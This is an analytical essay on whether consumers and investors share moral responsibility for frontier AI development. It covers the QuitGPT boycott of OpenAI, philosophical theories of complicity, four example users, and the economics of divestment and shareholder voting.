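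About a quarter of the companies made a concession. In 2001, for example, Toyota withdrew an advertisement that the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson had called racist and announced a 35% increase in its minority-spending budget. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008), an earlier analysis of boycotts from the same years, found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention. The effect was stronger when the company's reputation had already declined.

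That success rate is probably too high for boycotts in general, because King's sample contains only boycotts that a national newspaper covered. Coverage may follow success as well as cause it, since journalists are more interested in a boycott that looks likely to win.

QuitGPT had several of the advantages King identifies. It had one famous target and a celebrity supporter, and it began when OpenAI was already getting bad press. But King found that large, established organisations attract more coverage than informal groups, and QuitGPT was a loose coalition. OpenAI also had no publicly traded shares to fall, though it was about to announce a $122 billion funding round and had good reason to avoid a long public fight in the same month.

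Corporations and Health Watch's *Blacklisted Businesses* summarises evidence that politicians return a larger share of a company's donations after activists boycott it. Embarrassing politicians might matter less in the ChatGPT campaign, because the Brockmans gave their own money, and gave it to political funds rather than to candidates.

King has also wondered whether boycotts are losing their force. In 2017 he said there were so many that a company might do better to wait until the news moved on. OpenAI amended the Pentagon contract without waiting, but waiting would have been a sensible response to the demands about donations.

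### Bregman's case for a single target

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman was one of QuitGPT's first prominent supporters. In the Irish Examiner opinion piece *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, he argues that successful boycotts, such as those of Nestlé in 1977 and Bud Light in 2023, are narrow and easy. He thinks earlier campaigns against Facebook and Amazon failed because they asked too much. Leaving Facebook meant losing family photos and community groups, whereas anyone can cancel ChatGPT in ten seconds and find an equally good chatbot.

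Bregman also thinks OpenAI is vulnerable because it badly needs revenue and investors watch its subscriber numbers. In a passage reprinted in Information for Practice's *Quit ChatGPT* (2026), he tells free users to delete the app too, because their conversations "still feed the machine".

King's research supports Bregman on choosing one prominent company. The claim that leaving is easy is fair for casual users, but TechRadar points out that it is a real inconvenience for people who have built ChatGPT into their work. Anthropic had recently reduced that inconvenience by letting people import what another chatbot had remembered about them. Such features make it easier both to leave OpenAI and to return.

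The bigger problem is that users who leave may start paying another frontier developer. QuitGPT recommended some smaller services that promise more privacy, such as Confer and Lumo, but also Claude and Gemini. When a person moves a $20 monthly subscription from ChatGPT to Claude, the total money available for frontier AI stays the same.

Switching makes sense for someone who objects to Brockman's donations or to OpenAI's contract, because it punishes OpenAI and rewards a competitor that made a different choice. It also gives every developer some evidence that refusing a military customer can win other customers, which is how Amodei's race to the top is supposed to work.

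Switching to Anthropic makes much less sense as a protest against the speed of AI development, because Anthropic also uses its revenue to develop more powerful models. It is consistent with that worry only if the user believes that Anthropic is considerably safer than OpenAI or that its success will make OpenAI safer. Otherwise, the consistent choice is to stop paying all AI companies.

### Marcus's case for a general boycott

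Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, argued for a boycott in September. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) accuses the leading companies of doing something dangerous and irreversible without the public's consent. His immediate prompt was a post by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10% and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

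Marcus doesn't expect human extinction, because he thinks people are too resilient and too widely spread. He worries about lesser catastrophes, such as engineered pathogens, wars that disinformation starts or worsens, and attacks on critical infrastructure. He objects that companies have given large language models access to the internet even though the models are unreliable. He wants developers to stop building, or at least deploying, AI that people can't trust. Since he has lost faith that the American government will act, he leans towards a boycott as a last resort.

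Marcus does not want a permanent ban, and would lift the boycott if the companies got "their house in order". That condition is much harder to meet than QuitGPT's demands. Altman could change a contract over a weekend, but Marcus himself says the industry has no real method for making these models reliable. One developer also couldn't end a general boycott by behaving better unless the boycotters agreed to exempt it, and a company that expects to lose its customers whatever it does has less reason to improve.

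A general boycott would therefore have to work mainly by cutting developers' revenue, and according to King's evidence, boycotts are bad at this. Personal subscriptions are also a small part of Anthropic's business. Even if 50 million subscribers gave up AI for a year, this would delay a developer's research by only about ten days, by the middle estimate of what a subscription buys. A boycott that persuaded large employers to stop buying would do far more, but those customers have the most to lose by stopping.

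A general boycott might still be worthwhile for the publicity. Marcus has given up on the government, but influencing it may be his best hope. If millions of people refused a product they find useful, that would be an unusually clear sign of public concern, and politicians might respond even if the companies didn't.

### How far people can abstain

An ordinary person can't avoid AI altogether. KESQ's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026) points out that people can cancel subscriptions and delete apps, but AI also runs inside search engines, email, banking, maps and phones. The article originally came from WebFX, a marketing firm that recommends using AI "intentionally" over boycotting it. The firm therefore has some interest in the answer, but the practical point is correct.

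In his proposal, Marcus objects to generative AI but explicitly accepts older kinds, such as route planners and recommendation engines. Generative AI is harder to avoid in a search engine that puts a chatbot's answer above the results, although some services let people turn such features off.

A partial boycott can still have an effect. But employees have less choice than private customers, because they could miss a promotion or lose their job if they refuse to use their firm's AI.

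Cecile (2026), a programmer who expects AI to do terrible harm, makes a broader objection in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*. She argues that nobody can uninvent AI or boycott it out of existence. She accepts that a boycott might help but doesn't think it will work, and she wants critics to aim for more. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to abolish AI. Marcus wants only a pause, though his boycott may be too weak to achieve even that.

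### If Chinese developers carry on

Marcus expected many readers to ask whether Chinese developers might take the lead if Americans deprived their own of money. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates that the gap between the two countries' best models has narrowed from 12–14 months to roughly two or three months. It adds that in April 2026 four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. People who leave ChatGPT might therefore move to a Chinese model, and some businesses looking for a cheap replacement probably would.

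This objection hardly affects QuitGPT. Whatever Chinese companies do, OpenAI's executives can stop donating to a political fund, and OpenAI can refuse to help with surveillance. The objection is a problem for people who want to slow down AI everywhere, or who fear that China would put advanced AI to worse uses than the United States would.

The size of the boycott matters even to critics who fear it would help China. A ten-day delay would not erase American developers' two-month lead. To do that, a boycott would have to be several times as effective, so critics can't easily argue both that boycotts achieve nothing and that this one would let China win the AI race.

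Marcus thinks it is time to make a deal with China. He also agrees with the journalist Derek Thompson's response to the companies' claim that they must build something they consider dangerous because China will. Thompson argues that if that is truly their reason, they should be among the strongest supporters of an agreement that would let both sides stop.

But Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote in June that there was little sign of an agreement on AI arms control. American consumers also have very little influence over the Chinese government, so a boycott could at most push the US government towards negotiating.

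Some critics doubt that the race is as urgent as the companies claim. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives promoted the idea, including by using a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". They had an obvious commercial motive, since a country that believes it is in a race is less likely to regulate its own AI companies. That motive is a reason to check the claim carefully, but the narrow gap between American and Chinese models suggests that at least the competition is real.

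## Whether users share responsibility when their choice changes nothing

A person who cancels a $20 subscription probably delays AI research by a fraction of a second, or not at all. But some philosophers think that people can be responsible for a harm even when their own choice makes no difference to it, because they took part in it, knowingly helped, or belong to the system that produces it.

### Taking part in what a group does

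In February 1945, Allied bombers started a firestorm in Dresden that killed tens of thousands of people. So many airmen took part that none of them made a significant difference to the result. In *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz (2000) still holds each of them accountable for the firestorm.

Kutz's reason is that each airman had a participatory intention, meaning an intention to do his part in something a group does together. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) explains the idea with Kutz's example of a picnic. One friend buys wine and the other buys cheese so that they can have a picnic together, and each can then say of the picnic, "we did it". Under Kutz's Complicity Principle, each participant in a joint wrong is accountable for all of it, "independently of the actual difference I make."

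Being accountable doesn't make each airman guilty of tens of thousands of murders. For Kutz, participation is enough to make someone accountable, but the right response depends on the person's position and relation to the victims. The blog post *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* suggests that nobody should accuse the airmen of homicide, but that they owe regret, remembrance and perhaps active support for peace with Germany after the war.

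Kutz also applies the principle to employees. An engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some are used to make land mines. The engineer may dislike the company's aims but takes part in them by continuing to work there. Similarly, a programmer who writes training software at OpenAI takes part in developing its next model.

A subscriber, who wants help with letters and spreadsheets, is harder to include. If OpenAI abandoned its research tomorrow but kept ChatGPT running, the subscriber would still have everything the $20 was meant to buy. In *Problematic Accountability* (2010), Kutz sees the same difficulty with individual polluters. He says that, unlike the airmen, they do not intentionally take part in a collective act, so his principle lacks its usual basis. Most AI users seem closer to the polluters than to the airmen.

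Some users do see themselves as part of the project. They rate answers to help train the next model, or subscribe because they want a particular company to reach superintelligence first. Francis, in a thesis on climate ethics, defends a "quasi-participatory" accountability for people who identify with a group's behaviour and see themselves as acting with the group. Awkwardly, this implies that someone who moved to Claude to support Anthropic's values would share more responsibility for Anthropic's wrongs than someone who only wanted a better coding agent.

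If responsibility depends on intentions, people are also tempted to describe their own intentions generously. Kutz imagines Miriam, a pacifist whose research in a laboratory funded by the US Defense Department has likely military uses. She says that she only works in the lab. Kutz thinks this disclaimer is psychologically implausible, given what she does all day. Pauer-Studer objects that some people rationalise so well that they would feel no tension. She would ask instead whether a person's professional role depends on the organisation's principles. That test covers a developer's staff but not its customers, who have no role in the company.

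### Helping knowingly

For Lepora and Goodin, knowingly contributing to a wrong is enough for complicity, even if the contributor neither joins in nor shares the wrongdoer's purpose (*Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. On Complicity and Compromise (2013)*, a set of reading notes on their book). A subscriber who thinks a developer is acting wrongly and keeps paying can therefore be complicit.

How much blame someone deserves is a separate question. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* lists several factors: how bad the wrong is, how large the contribution is, how close it is to the harm, whether it is reversible, and whether the person made the plan or merely went along with it. Firing a rifle, for example, is closer to a killing than obtaining the rifle. By these measures, ordinary subscribers deserve fairly little blame. Engineers, executives and investors all make decisions between the payment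 and any harm, and subscribers take no part in those decisions. Subscribers can also stop paying next month, though they can't take back what they have already spent.

However, a small contribution to something terrible may still matter. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, a year's subscription removes about five months of expected life in total, using the middle estimate of how much it adds to research. Few people would call it trivial to shorten a stranger's life by five months, though here the loss is spread across 8 billion people, none of whom could notice their share. A subscriber can't use Lepora and Goodin's account to work out whether to expect this loss or an equally large gain.

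The account also offers little help with someone whose payment adds nothing, because it requires a contribution that is at least potentially causal. Eriksson (2019), in *Omitting to Emit*, examines this account and Kutz's and concludes that the idea of complicity is redundant, because in every supposed case someone either wrongfully causes harm or does nothing wrong.

Eriksson still holds consumers responsible. He argues that everyone along a supply chain, from raw-material suppliers to final buyers, jointly causes the product's greenhouse gas emissions. In his view, an action can be a cause by belonging to a set of actions on which the harm depends.

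Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara push a car off a cliff, and any two of them could have done it. The car would have fallen without Ann. But if neither Ann nor Ben had pushed, it would have stayed where it was, so Ann's push is among the causes. (The set can't include idle members, or every bystander would count as a cause too.)

Subscribers are joint causes of a new model in this sense if the developer could not have built it without a large enough group of them. Anthropic's customers as a whole probably meet this condition, since they now pay for most of its research. *Whose Fault Is It?* (2023) proposes a broader idea of causal contribution for harms that nobody coordinates. If either approach is right, the fact that a subscriber's own payment changed nothing may be a poor excuse.

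Eriksson says that people are to blame for harm they cause only if they have the necessary knowledge and can stop without excessive sacrifice. He thinks people can rarely be excused for their emissions on these grounds. More AI users may be excused, because the alleged harms of AI are newer and more disputed.

### Belonging to an unjust system

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed her account of responsibility while writing about clothing made in sweatshops. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, explains why Young thought that looking for a guilty party was not enough. Shoppers say they didn't know, managers say they followed instructions, and factory owners say competition left them no choice. Each excuse may be partly true, but the working conditions stay the same.

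Young therefore adds a "social connection model", in which people who take part in processes that produce injustice, or who benefit from them, share a duty to change those processes. The duty concerns future change and doesn't depend on blame. Governments, manufacturers and consumers all have it, and so do the exploited workers, who know the conditions best and have the strongest motive to change them. How much each person should do depends on their power, what they gain from the system, their interest in changing it and their ability to organise with others.

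Buddeberg applies this to the people who label the data used to train AI. Many of them, particularly in East Africa and South-East Asia, work very long hours on short contracts for pay at or below subsistence level. She finds their conditions strikingly similar to those in Young's sweatshops. Few users know how much of this work goes into a chatbot, partly because companies hide it.

Buddeberg sees a difference between cheap clothes and AI, because most people in rich countries can do without another T-shirt, but AI has become almost impossible to avoid. She therefore puts her hopes in collective action, such as international trade unions, stricter regulation and higher taxes on AI companies. On this view, a subscriber can keep paying for ChatGPT and still do their share, for example by supporting data workers who are trying to organise.

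Young's view runs into difficulty if a subscriber does nothing to work for change for twenty years. If other people can fairly criticise the subscriber, the view involves blame after all. If they can't, it is hard to see what makes working for change a duty. Young's defenders could reply that the subscriber can fairly be criticised, but for failing to work for change rather than for buying the product.

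The model also gives little guidance on how much a person should do. AI subscribers are connected to injustice through their clothes, phones and food as well, and they could reasonably spend their limited free time on something other than AI.

### The case for using AI with a clear conscience

A defender of AI use can deny that AI developers do anything wrong. Carmakers know that drivers will kill people with their cars, yet few of us think it wrong to make or buy a car. We expect carmakers to take reasonable precautions and accept that some harm will remain. Someone who thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe is very low, or that careful companies are reducing it, can say the same about AI developers. In that case, neither Kutz's principle nor Lepora and Goodin's account would make users complicit, because there would be no wrong for users to be complicit in.

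AI use has considerable benefits. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (Klenk, 2025) lists relief from routine work, wider access to information and help, and support when no person is available. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) reports on 24 people who used chatbots at least weekly for emotional support. All 24 said they got useful information, and 22 described feeling better during or after their conversations. One tried a method the chatbot had taught them for talking with their partner, and the situation improved.

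Volpato and colleagues recruited only frequent users, who presumably like the product more than most people do. But they also cite an estimate that at least 70% of people with mental illness worldwide receive no treatment, so for many the alternative to a chatbot is no help. AI also benefits people who never use it, such as a patient whose doctor uses it to spot a disease earlier. If the good outweighs the harm, a subscriber is helping pay for something worthwhile.

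Responsibility for a lawful product may also rest with its maker and the state rather than the buyer. Shoppers rely on manufacturers, who know the product, and on governments, which can test, tax or ban it, instead of testing a car's brakes or inspecting factories themselves. Experts disagree about whether frontier AI is safe, and if customers had to settle such questions before buying, almost no one could buy anything complicated.

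Finally, the developer decides what to do with the money. A customer who pays a plumber to fix a sink isn't responsible if the plumber spends the fee on burglary tools.

Together, these arguments make a good case for most everyday use, but each has limits. The plumber comparison works only if the customer couldn't foresee the burglary, whereas AI developers openly use their revenue to build more powerful models. The argument from lawfulness holds only if the state regulates the dangers adequately. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues note in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) that the American AI industry has recently turned to lobbying against regulation. Customers who know this can't assume that the law has dealt with the dangers.

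The people who benefit also differ from those who are harmed. A student's better essay does not compensate an underpaid data worker. The benefit of a subscription is only what it adds to the next best option, which may be a free plan that is nearly as good.

Paying an AI company might be right even if it makes the user complicit, just as an aid agency might be right to deliver aid even if it also has to supply a warlord. Lepora and Goodin (2015) allow for complicity when it is the only way to achieve a greater good.

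### Whether blaming users lets companies off

*How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) argues that moral criticism of users distracts attention from companies and governments. Its examples include fans attacking Taylor Swift for allegedly using AI in a music video, and calls to stop thanking chatbots because politeness wastes computing power. The paper also objects to the small notice telling ChatGPT's users to check important information, which leaves them to catch the product's mistakes. Meanwhile, chatbots suggest follow-up questions that encourage people to use them more.

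Banner's *Beyond Complicity* similarly complains that accusations of complicity have so far been better at implicating "supporting players" than at deterring powerful people, though it accepts that the fear of being called complicit can restrain companies.

One reply is that responsibility isn't a fixed sum divided among the people involved. Two people who rob a bank together are each responsible for the whole robbery. The philosopher Blomberg discusses a case in which Stringer brings about Mouzone's death through what he tells Omar, who does the shooting. Blomberg argues that Omar's free choice doesn't in itself reduce Stringer's blame, and that both men can be fully blameworthy. Stringer wanted Mouzone dead, so he is a poor model for an AI subscriber, but the case does show that one person's responsibility need not reduce another's. Similarly, customers' responsibility for a careless release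 by OpenAI doesn't reduce the company's own.

Maitra and colleagues don't deny that users bear some responsibility. They worry that public attention is limited, and they cite climate research in which talk of individual responsibility often crowded out talk of the system. *Individualism Structuralism and Climate Change* (Blog of the APA, 2021) describes popular memes that also set the two against each other. Their political worry is reasonable, and the point about fixed sums doesn't resolve it.

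But the evidence comes from another subject, and the ChatGPT boycott is a partial counterexample. QuitGPT asked individuals to cancel, yet the publicity focused on OpenAI's Pentagon contract and its president's donations. An appeal to users is less likely to excuse a company if it includes a demand the company can meet, which advice not to say "please" to a chatbot does not.

### What users and the public think

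Li and colleagues surveyed 960 people in the United States in August 2025 and asked who should address the potential harms of generative AI. Participants answered in their own words and could name more than one group:

| Who should address the harms | Share of participants |
| --- | --- |
| Governments and regulators | 48.9% |
| AI companies | 46.7% |
| Users | 11.6% |
| The general public | 7.1% |

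Almost 30% said the job should not fall to a single group. Those who named users often wanted them to check a chatbot's answers and not rely on it too much. Some of those who named the public wanted it to hold companies and governments to account, which is close to Young's view.

Participants weren't asked about each group separately, so these numbers don't show that most people think users have no responsibility. The sample was also unusual, because 93% of participants already used generative AI. An earlier survey that Li and colleagues cite found that Americans gave individuals more responsibility than corporations, so the wording of the question may matter a great deal.

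Participants in the survey often mentioned that chatbots make things up, but rarely mentioned problems in how companies develop them, such as the way they collect data. Many users therefore seem to lack the knowledge that Lepora and Goodin require for complicity in those wrongs.

Other users distrust the developers but keep using AI. In interviews and diaries, 8 of Volpato and colleagues' 24 participants expressed concerns that developers cared mainly about profit or escaped responsibility, and that AI might be harming society or the environment. The researchers had chosen only frequent users, so the study could not include anyone who had quit over such concerns.

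Some people avoid generative AI tools for ethical reasons. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) categorized the ethical reasons that scientists who program gave for not using them. The environment came up 25 times, and concerns about the companies or how they produce and use AI came up 24 times.

Many of Volpato and colleagues' participants also said that users were mainly responsible when a conversation went badly, because users control it. One said that nobody had forced the person to trust the AI. The researchers warn that most participants were thinking of users in general and might answer differently about harm to themselves. Someone can also hold users responsible for how they use a chatbot without holding them responsible for what the developer does with their money.

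### Four users

People who use the same model can differ greatly in what they know, what else they could do, how much they contribute and what good comes of it:

| User | Knowledge of the alleged wrongs | Alternatives | Scale | Main benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student on a free plan | Little | Many | One free account | Faster studying |
| Employee who must use AI | Some | Few, without risking the job | One paid seat | Keeping the job |
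| Safety researcher with a paid plan | A great deal | Some | $240 a year | Finding faults that could hurt others |
| Executive buying for 10,000 staff | As much as the firm cares to find out | Many | $2.4 million a year | Higher profits, perhaps better services |

Under Lepora and Goodin's theory, the student is barely complicit, and perhaps not complicit at all if the free account costs the developer more than it brings in. Reading widely about AI risk would give the student the required knowledge but would not increase their contribution, so any blame would remain very small. Kutz's principle would apply only if the student meant to help build the next AI model. The student may have the most responsibility under Young's model, since they can join thousands of others in questioning the university's AI contracts.

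**The employee** may use AI far more than the student, but has less choice about it. Lepora and Goodin assign less blame when an act is less voluntary, and the threat of losing a job is serious pressure. *The social creation of morality and complicity in collective harms*, which draws on Kant's ethics, describes how people can have no innocent option when the arrangements they share with others are bad enough. An employee who refuses to use AI may leave colleagues with extra work or a family without an income. Someone in this position might reasonably regret their choice even if they don't deserve blame for it.

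An employee has less of an excuse for using AI if the employer only encourages it and the employee chooses it to finish early, and no excuse if the employee volunteers to run the firm's AI programme for a bonus. Employees who can't safely refuse alone might still negotiate together for a right to opt out, which is the kind of action Young recommends.

Safety researchers face what *To Post or Not to Post* calls the AI ethicist's dilemma. Someone who finds that a technology does harm risks becoming complicit by continuing to use it, but acting on the finding may be difficult and require sacrifices. The article's example is the social network X. The author wrote about the dilemma, kept using X until mid-2024 and admits to being a hypocrite.

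Researchers may have to use a product in order to study it. X has cut off researchers' access to its data, so studying the platform can mean opening an account, which adds to its user numbers. A safety researcher can't test how Claude behaves without running Claude, and may have to pay to do so.

The article separates describing a technology's effects, judging them, and acting to improve them, and discusses whether an ethicist can stop at judging. It also distinguishes duties that come with a job from obligations that people accept for themselves. A university can require its researchers to report results honestly, but it probably can't require them to cancel a subscription. A researcher who publicly calls AI development reckless may still feel bound to do more than the job demands.

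Researchers who study catastrophic risk can't plead ignorance of it, which counts against them when they pay for an AI subscription. The benefit of their research counts in their favour, but only for uses that contribute to it. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour may justify a paid plan, but planning a holiday on the same account adds nothing to that justification. The case for paying is weaker if a free plan or an open model would serve the research just as well. A charge of hypocrisy does not rebut the researchers' findings, however, because the result of a safety test does not depend on who paid for the subscription.

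**The executive** bears the most responsibility, because the purchase is large and the firm can afford to investigate the supplier. The executive can also compare developers, ask for outside evaluators' reports or postpone the purchase.

Collins and de Haan argue in *Interconnected Blameworthiness* that a person who influences other members of a group that does harm is also to blame for what those members contribute. So if employees use AI because the executive told them to, the executive may bear some of the responsibility that they escape for lack of choice. An ordinary purchase still wouldn't make the executive a participant in Kutz's sense, though a joint venture with the developer to train a new model probably would.

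The benefit matters most in this case because it can vary so much. A hospital that shortens its waiting lists has a much better justification than a firm that only wants to cut its wage bill. The director of a small charity who buys ten seats faces the same kind of decision with a thousandth of the money at stake.

### Making up for it

A user who feels uneasy but doesn't want to stop might donate to AI safety work instead. Eriksson argues that people can meet their duty not to do harm through emissions by offsetting them (paying someone else to make a reduction) or by persuading others to emit less. Offsetting suits carbon because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from. A user could offset the emissions from a chatbot's electricity.

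The risk of catastrophe has no such unit, although a rough calculation is possible. Take the 10% chance of extinction and the loss of about five months, or 0.42 years, of expected life from one year's subscription. If the world's 8 billion people have an average of 40 years left to live, a donation makes up for the loss if it reduces the probability of extinction by

0.42 / (8 billion × 40) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹²

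or about one in 760 billion. Suppose $1 billion of safety work reduces the probability by one percentage point. Each dollar then reduces it by one in 100 billion, so 13 cents is enough. If the work is a thousand times less effective, the user needs to give $130. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and some safety research might even speed up AI development.

A donation also has to reach the people who were harmed. An employer who underpays a cleaner can't settle the debt by giving money to a museum. Similarly, a gift to safety research does nothing for underpaid data workers, though a gift to an organisation that supports them might. And anyone who can afford to donate could usually cancel their subscription as well, so donating doesn't by itself justify keeping it.

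Kutz's view implies that a donation can't erase someone's participation, because their accountability doesn't depend on how much difference they made. The donation might still be a fitting response, like the airmen's support for peace. Young sees political action as the duty itself, so in her view there is nothing to offset.

Influencing others can achieve much more than canceling one's own subscription. A subscriber who persuades a large employer to buy 500 fewer seats removes 500 times as much revenue as canceling their own subscription would. Most political efforts are far less certain to have an effect, since a single letter to a legislator will almost never change a law. A user who keeps paying because one subscription makes no difference can't consistently claim that one letter makes up for paying.

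## What investors change, and what they answer for

A shareholder usually wants the company to grow, while a subscriber is paying for a service and might not mind if the company never built another model. Whether a shareholder's money helps the company grow depends partly on who sold the shares.

### The same $1,000, spent twice

Suppose one investor put $1,000 into Anthropic's stock-market offering in November 2026, at $83 a share. Another waited until the end of the first day of trading, when the price had reached $97.17, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), and spent $1,000 then. Existing holders sold about 2% of the shares in the offering, on the figures that Anthropic gives, so the first investor's money divides roughly as follows, before the banks' fees:

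| | Bought in the offering | Bought on the market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares for $1,000 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| Paid to Anthropic | $979 | $0 |
| Paid to earlier holders | $21 | $1,000 |

If the second investor's seller had bought in the offering, the seller made about $146 in a day. Anthropic got none of it.

The second purchase can still help the company, because buyers push up the share price. Nobody can measure what $1,000 does to a company this size, but suppose it raises Anthropic's total value by $1,000 and the rise lasts. If Anthropic later sells another 8% of itself, it will receive an extra $80.

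Large price movements matter much more. Anthropic's value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day and had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. The fall took no cash out of the company, but selling 8% of Anthropic would raise about $141 billion at the higher value and $80 billion at the lower one.

The share price also affects what it costs to hire people. An engineer who expects $830,000 a year in shares gets 10,000 of them at $83 each. If the price fell to $50, the company would have to grant 16,600 shares or risk losing the engineer to a competitor.

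Investors who fund a young company want to be able to sell their shares one day. Few would have backed an AI start-up in 2021 if they had expected never to find a buyer. People who buy existing shares therefore help make the earlier funding possible, though any one of them adds very little.

### What happens when some investors refuse

A company's cost of capital is the return that investors demand for funding it. If enough investors refuse to hold its shares, that return should rise. Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner explain why in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (2001), using a model of polluting companies. When environmentally minded investors avoid a polluter, fewer investors are left to share the risk of owning it. Each of them has to hold more, and will do so only at a lower price.

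If ten equally rich investors each own a tenth of a company and three sell their shares on principle, the other seven each have to hold 43% more. If the extra return they want for the risks specific to this company rises in proportion, from 1 percentage point to 1.43, a cost of capital of 10% becomes 10.43%. For a company that will produce $10 billion in cash next year and grow by 5% a year, that increase cuts its value from $200 billion to $184 billion.

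The example exaggerates, because the seven investors could make room by selling other shares that carry similar risks. Berk and van Binsbergen (2023), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, allow for this. If f is the fraction of wealth that belongs to investors who refuse, their approximation is

extra cost of capital ≈ market risk premium × shunned share of the market × f/(1 − f) × (1 − correlation²)

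The market risk premium is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets, which Berk and van Binsbergen put at 6%. The correlation measures how closely the shunned shares move with the others. The closer it is to 1, the more easily one can replace the other, and the smaller the effect. They tried several inputs:

| Case | Wealth that refuses | Shunned share of market | Correlation | Extra cost, in percentage points |
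| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 2% | 27% | 0.93 | 0.004 |
| Highest estimate of ethical investing | 33% | 27% | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| Narrower list of shunned shares | 2% | 18% | 0.80 | 0.008 |

By the main estimate, the $200 billion company would lose less than $200 million in value. Even if a third of investors refused to invest, it would lose only about $4 billion.

Share prices give some support to these small numbers. Berk and van Binsbergen looked at American companies that joined or left an ethical share index between 2002 and 2021. Prices rose 0.24% when companies joined, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Berk told Gelfand (2021), in *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*, that at least 86% of investors would have to refuse to hold a company's shares before its cost of capital rose by 1%. Van Binsbergen told Knowledge at Wharton that some investors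 will hold more of the shunned shares "for almost no inducement".

### Why AI companies may be more exposed

Anthropic has promised to spend far more on compute than it has in cash, so it will probably need investors again, unlike an oil company, which can often pay for new wells out of its profits. The return those investors require will affect how much Anthropic can build.

Fast growth also makes a company's value more sensitive to the cost of capital. An extra 0.11 percentage points takes about 2% off the value of a company growing at 5% a year, but about 5% off one growing at 8%.

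It is less clear that the formula itself would give a larger number. If an AI developer's shares have a correlation of only 0.7 with the rest of the market, the last term is almost four times as large as in the main estimate. But a boycott of one developer might cover only 2% of the market, rather than 27%. If 2% of investors took part, the two changes together would give an extra cost of about 0.001 percentage points, even less than before. Including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet in the boycott would cover far more of the market, but would make it harder to persuade investors to join.

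The formula also assumes a market in which anyone can buy. A private company raising money has to persuade a small number of investors, and one refusal can delay a deal or worsen its terms. Lenders can also worsen terms, and Anthropic's wanted noticeably more interest on chip debt without Broadcom's support. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) cites a review that found that divestment had little lasting effect on the prices of listed shares but some effect on valuations and the cost of capital elsewhere. A critic who wants to make AI development more expensive would therefore do better to refuse to join a private funding round or buy a bond than to sell shares on the Nasdaq.

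Some investors may refuse to invest for the opposite reason, because a company might put safety before profit. Axios suggested that some might pay less for Anthropic's shares because it is a public benefit corporation. If concern about profit keeps investors away, they make caution more expensive, just as ethical investors hope to make pollution more expensive.

### When dearer money makes a company worse

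A company that has to pay more for capital may cut the spending its critics want. Hartzmark and Shue (2024), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, compare Travelers, an insurer that emits about one ton of carbon per million dollars of revenue, with Martin Marietta, a supplier of building materials that emits about 1,000. Ethical investors tend to favour Travelers, which has few emissions to cut. Martin Marietta had paid for cleaner ways of making cement and could easily go back to dirtier ones if it ran short of money.

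Clean equipment costs a lot at the start and pays off slowly, and the same can be true of safety work. Suppose a developer could spend $100 million on testing that would save it $133 million in lawsuits and lost customers three years later, a return of 10% a year. The testing is worth paying for if the developer's capital costs 8% a year, but not if it costs 12%.

Hartzmark and Shue tested whether access to money affected companies' emissions, rather than the reverse. One test used good and bad years for the rest of a company's industry, which the company's own emissions were unlikely to have caused. High emitters emitted less per unit of output when money was easy to raise and more when it was hard to raise, while low emitters barely changed. For high emitters, each extra percentage point on the cost of capital was associated with 6.2 more tonnes of emissions per million dollars of sales,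 according to The Evidence-Based Investor.

That is under 1% of Martin Marietta's emissions. And if Berk and van Binsbergen are right, selling shares adds far less than a percentage point, so it can't do much damage this way either. Hartzmark and Shue ask what would happen if ethical investors succeeded in changing companies' costs, and take no position on how far they have.

Their measure is emissions per unit of output. They accept that a company deprived of funding for long enough will shrink, and its total emissions with it, so divestment isn't counterproductive for someone who only wants polluters to be smaller. The same is true for a critic who wants AI development to slow down, since less money buys less compute. Critics who want development to be careful have more reason to worry, because a developer short of cash might release a model early or take a military contract it would otherwise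 refuse. For them, boycotting the most careful company could be the worst choice. No comparable study of AI developers exists, so the size of this risk is unknown.

### Selling or voting

The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation "exit" and staying to argue "voice". Broccardo and colleagues compare the two in a model where a company can pay to prevent a harm to the public and some investors care at least a little about other people.

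Suppose a safeguard costs a company $60 million and prevents $100 million of harm, so society gains $40 million. A shareholder who owns one millionth of the company loses $60, and will vote for the safeguard if they think a $40 million benefit to other people is worth $60 of their own money. A founder who owns a tenth loses $6 million, and will vote for it only if they value a dollar for other people at 15 cents or more of their own. Small shareholders therefore make better voters on such questions than founders or executives do, and the safeguard will pass if most of them are even slightly public-spirited.

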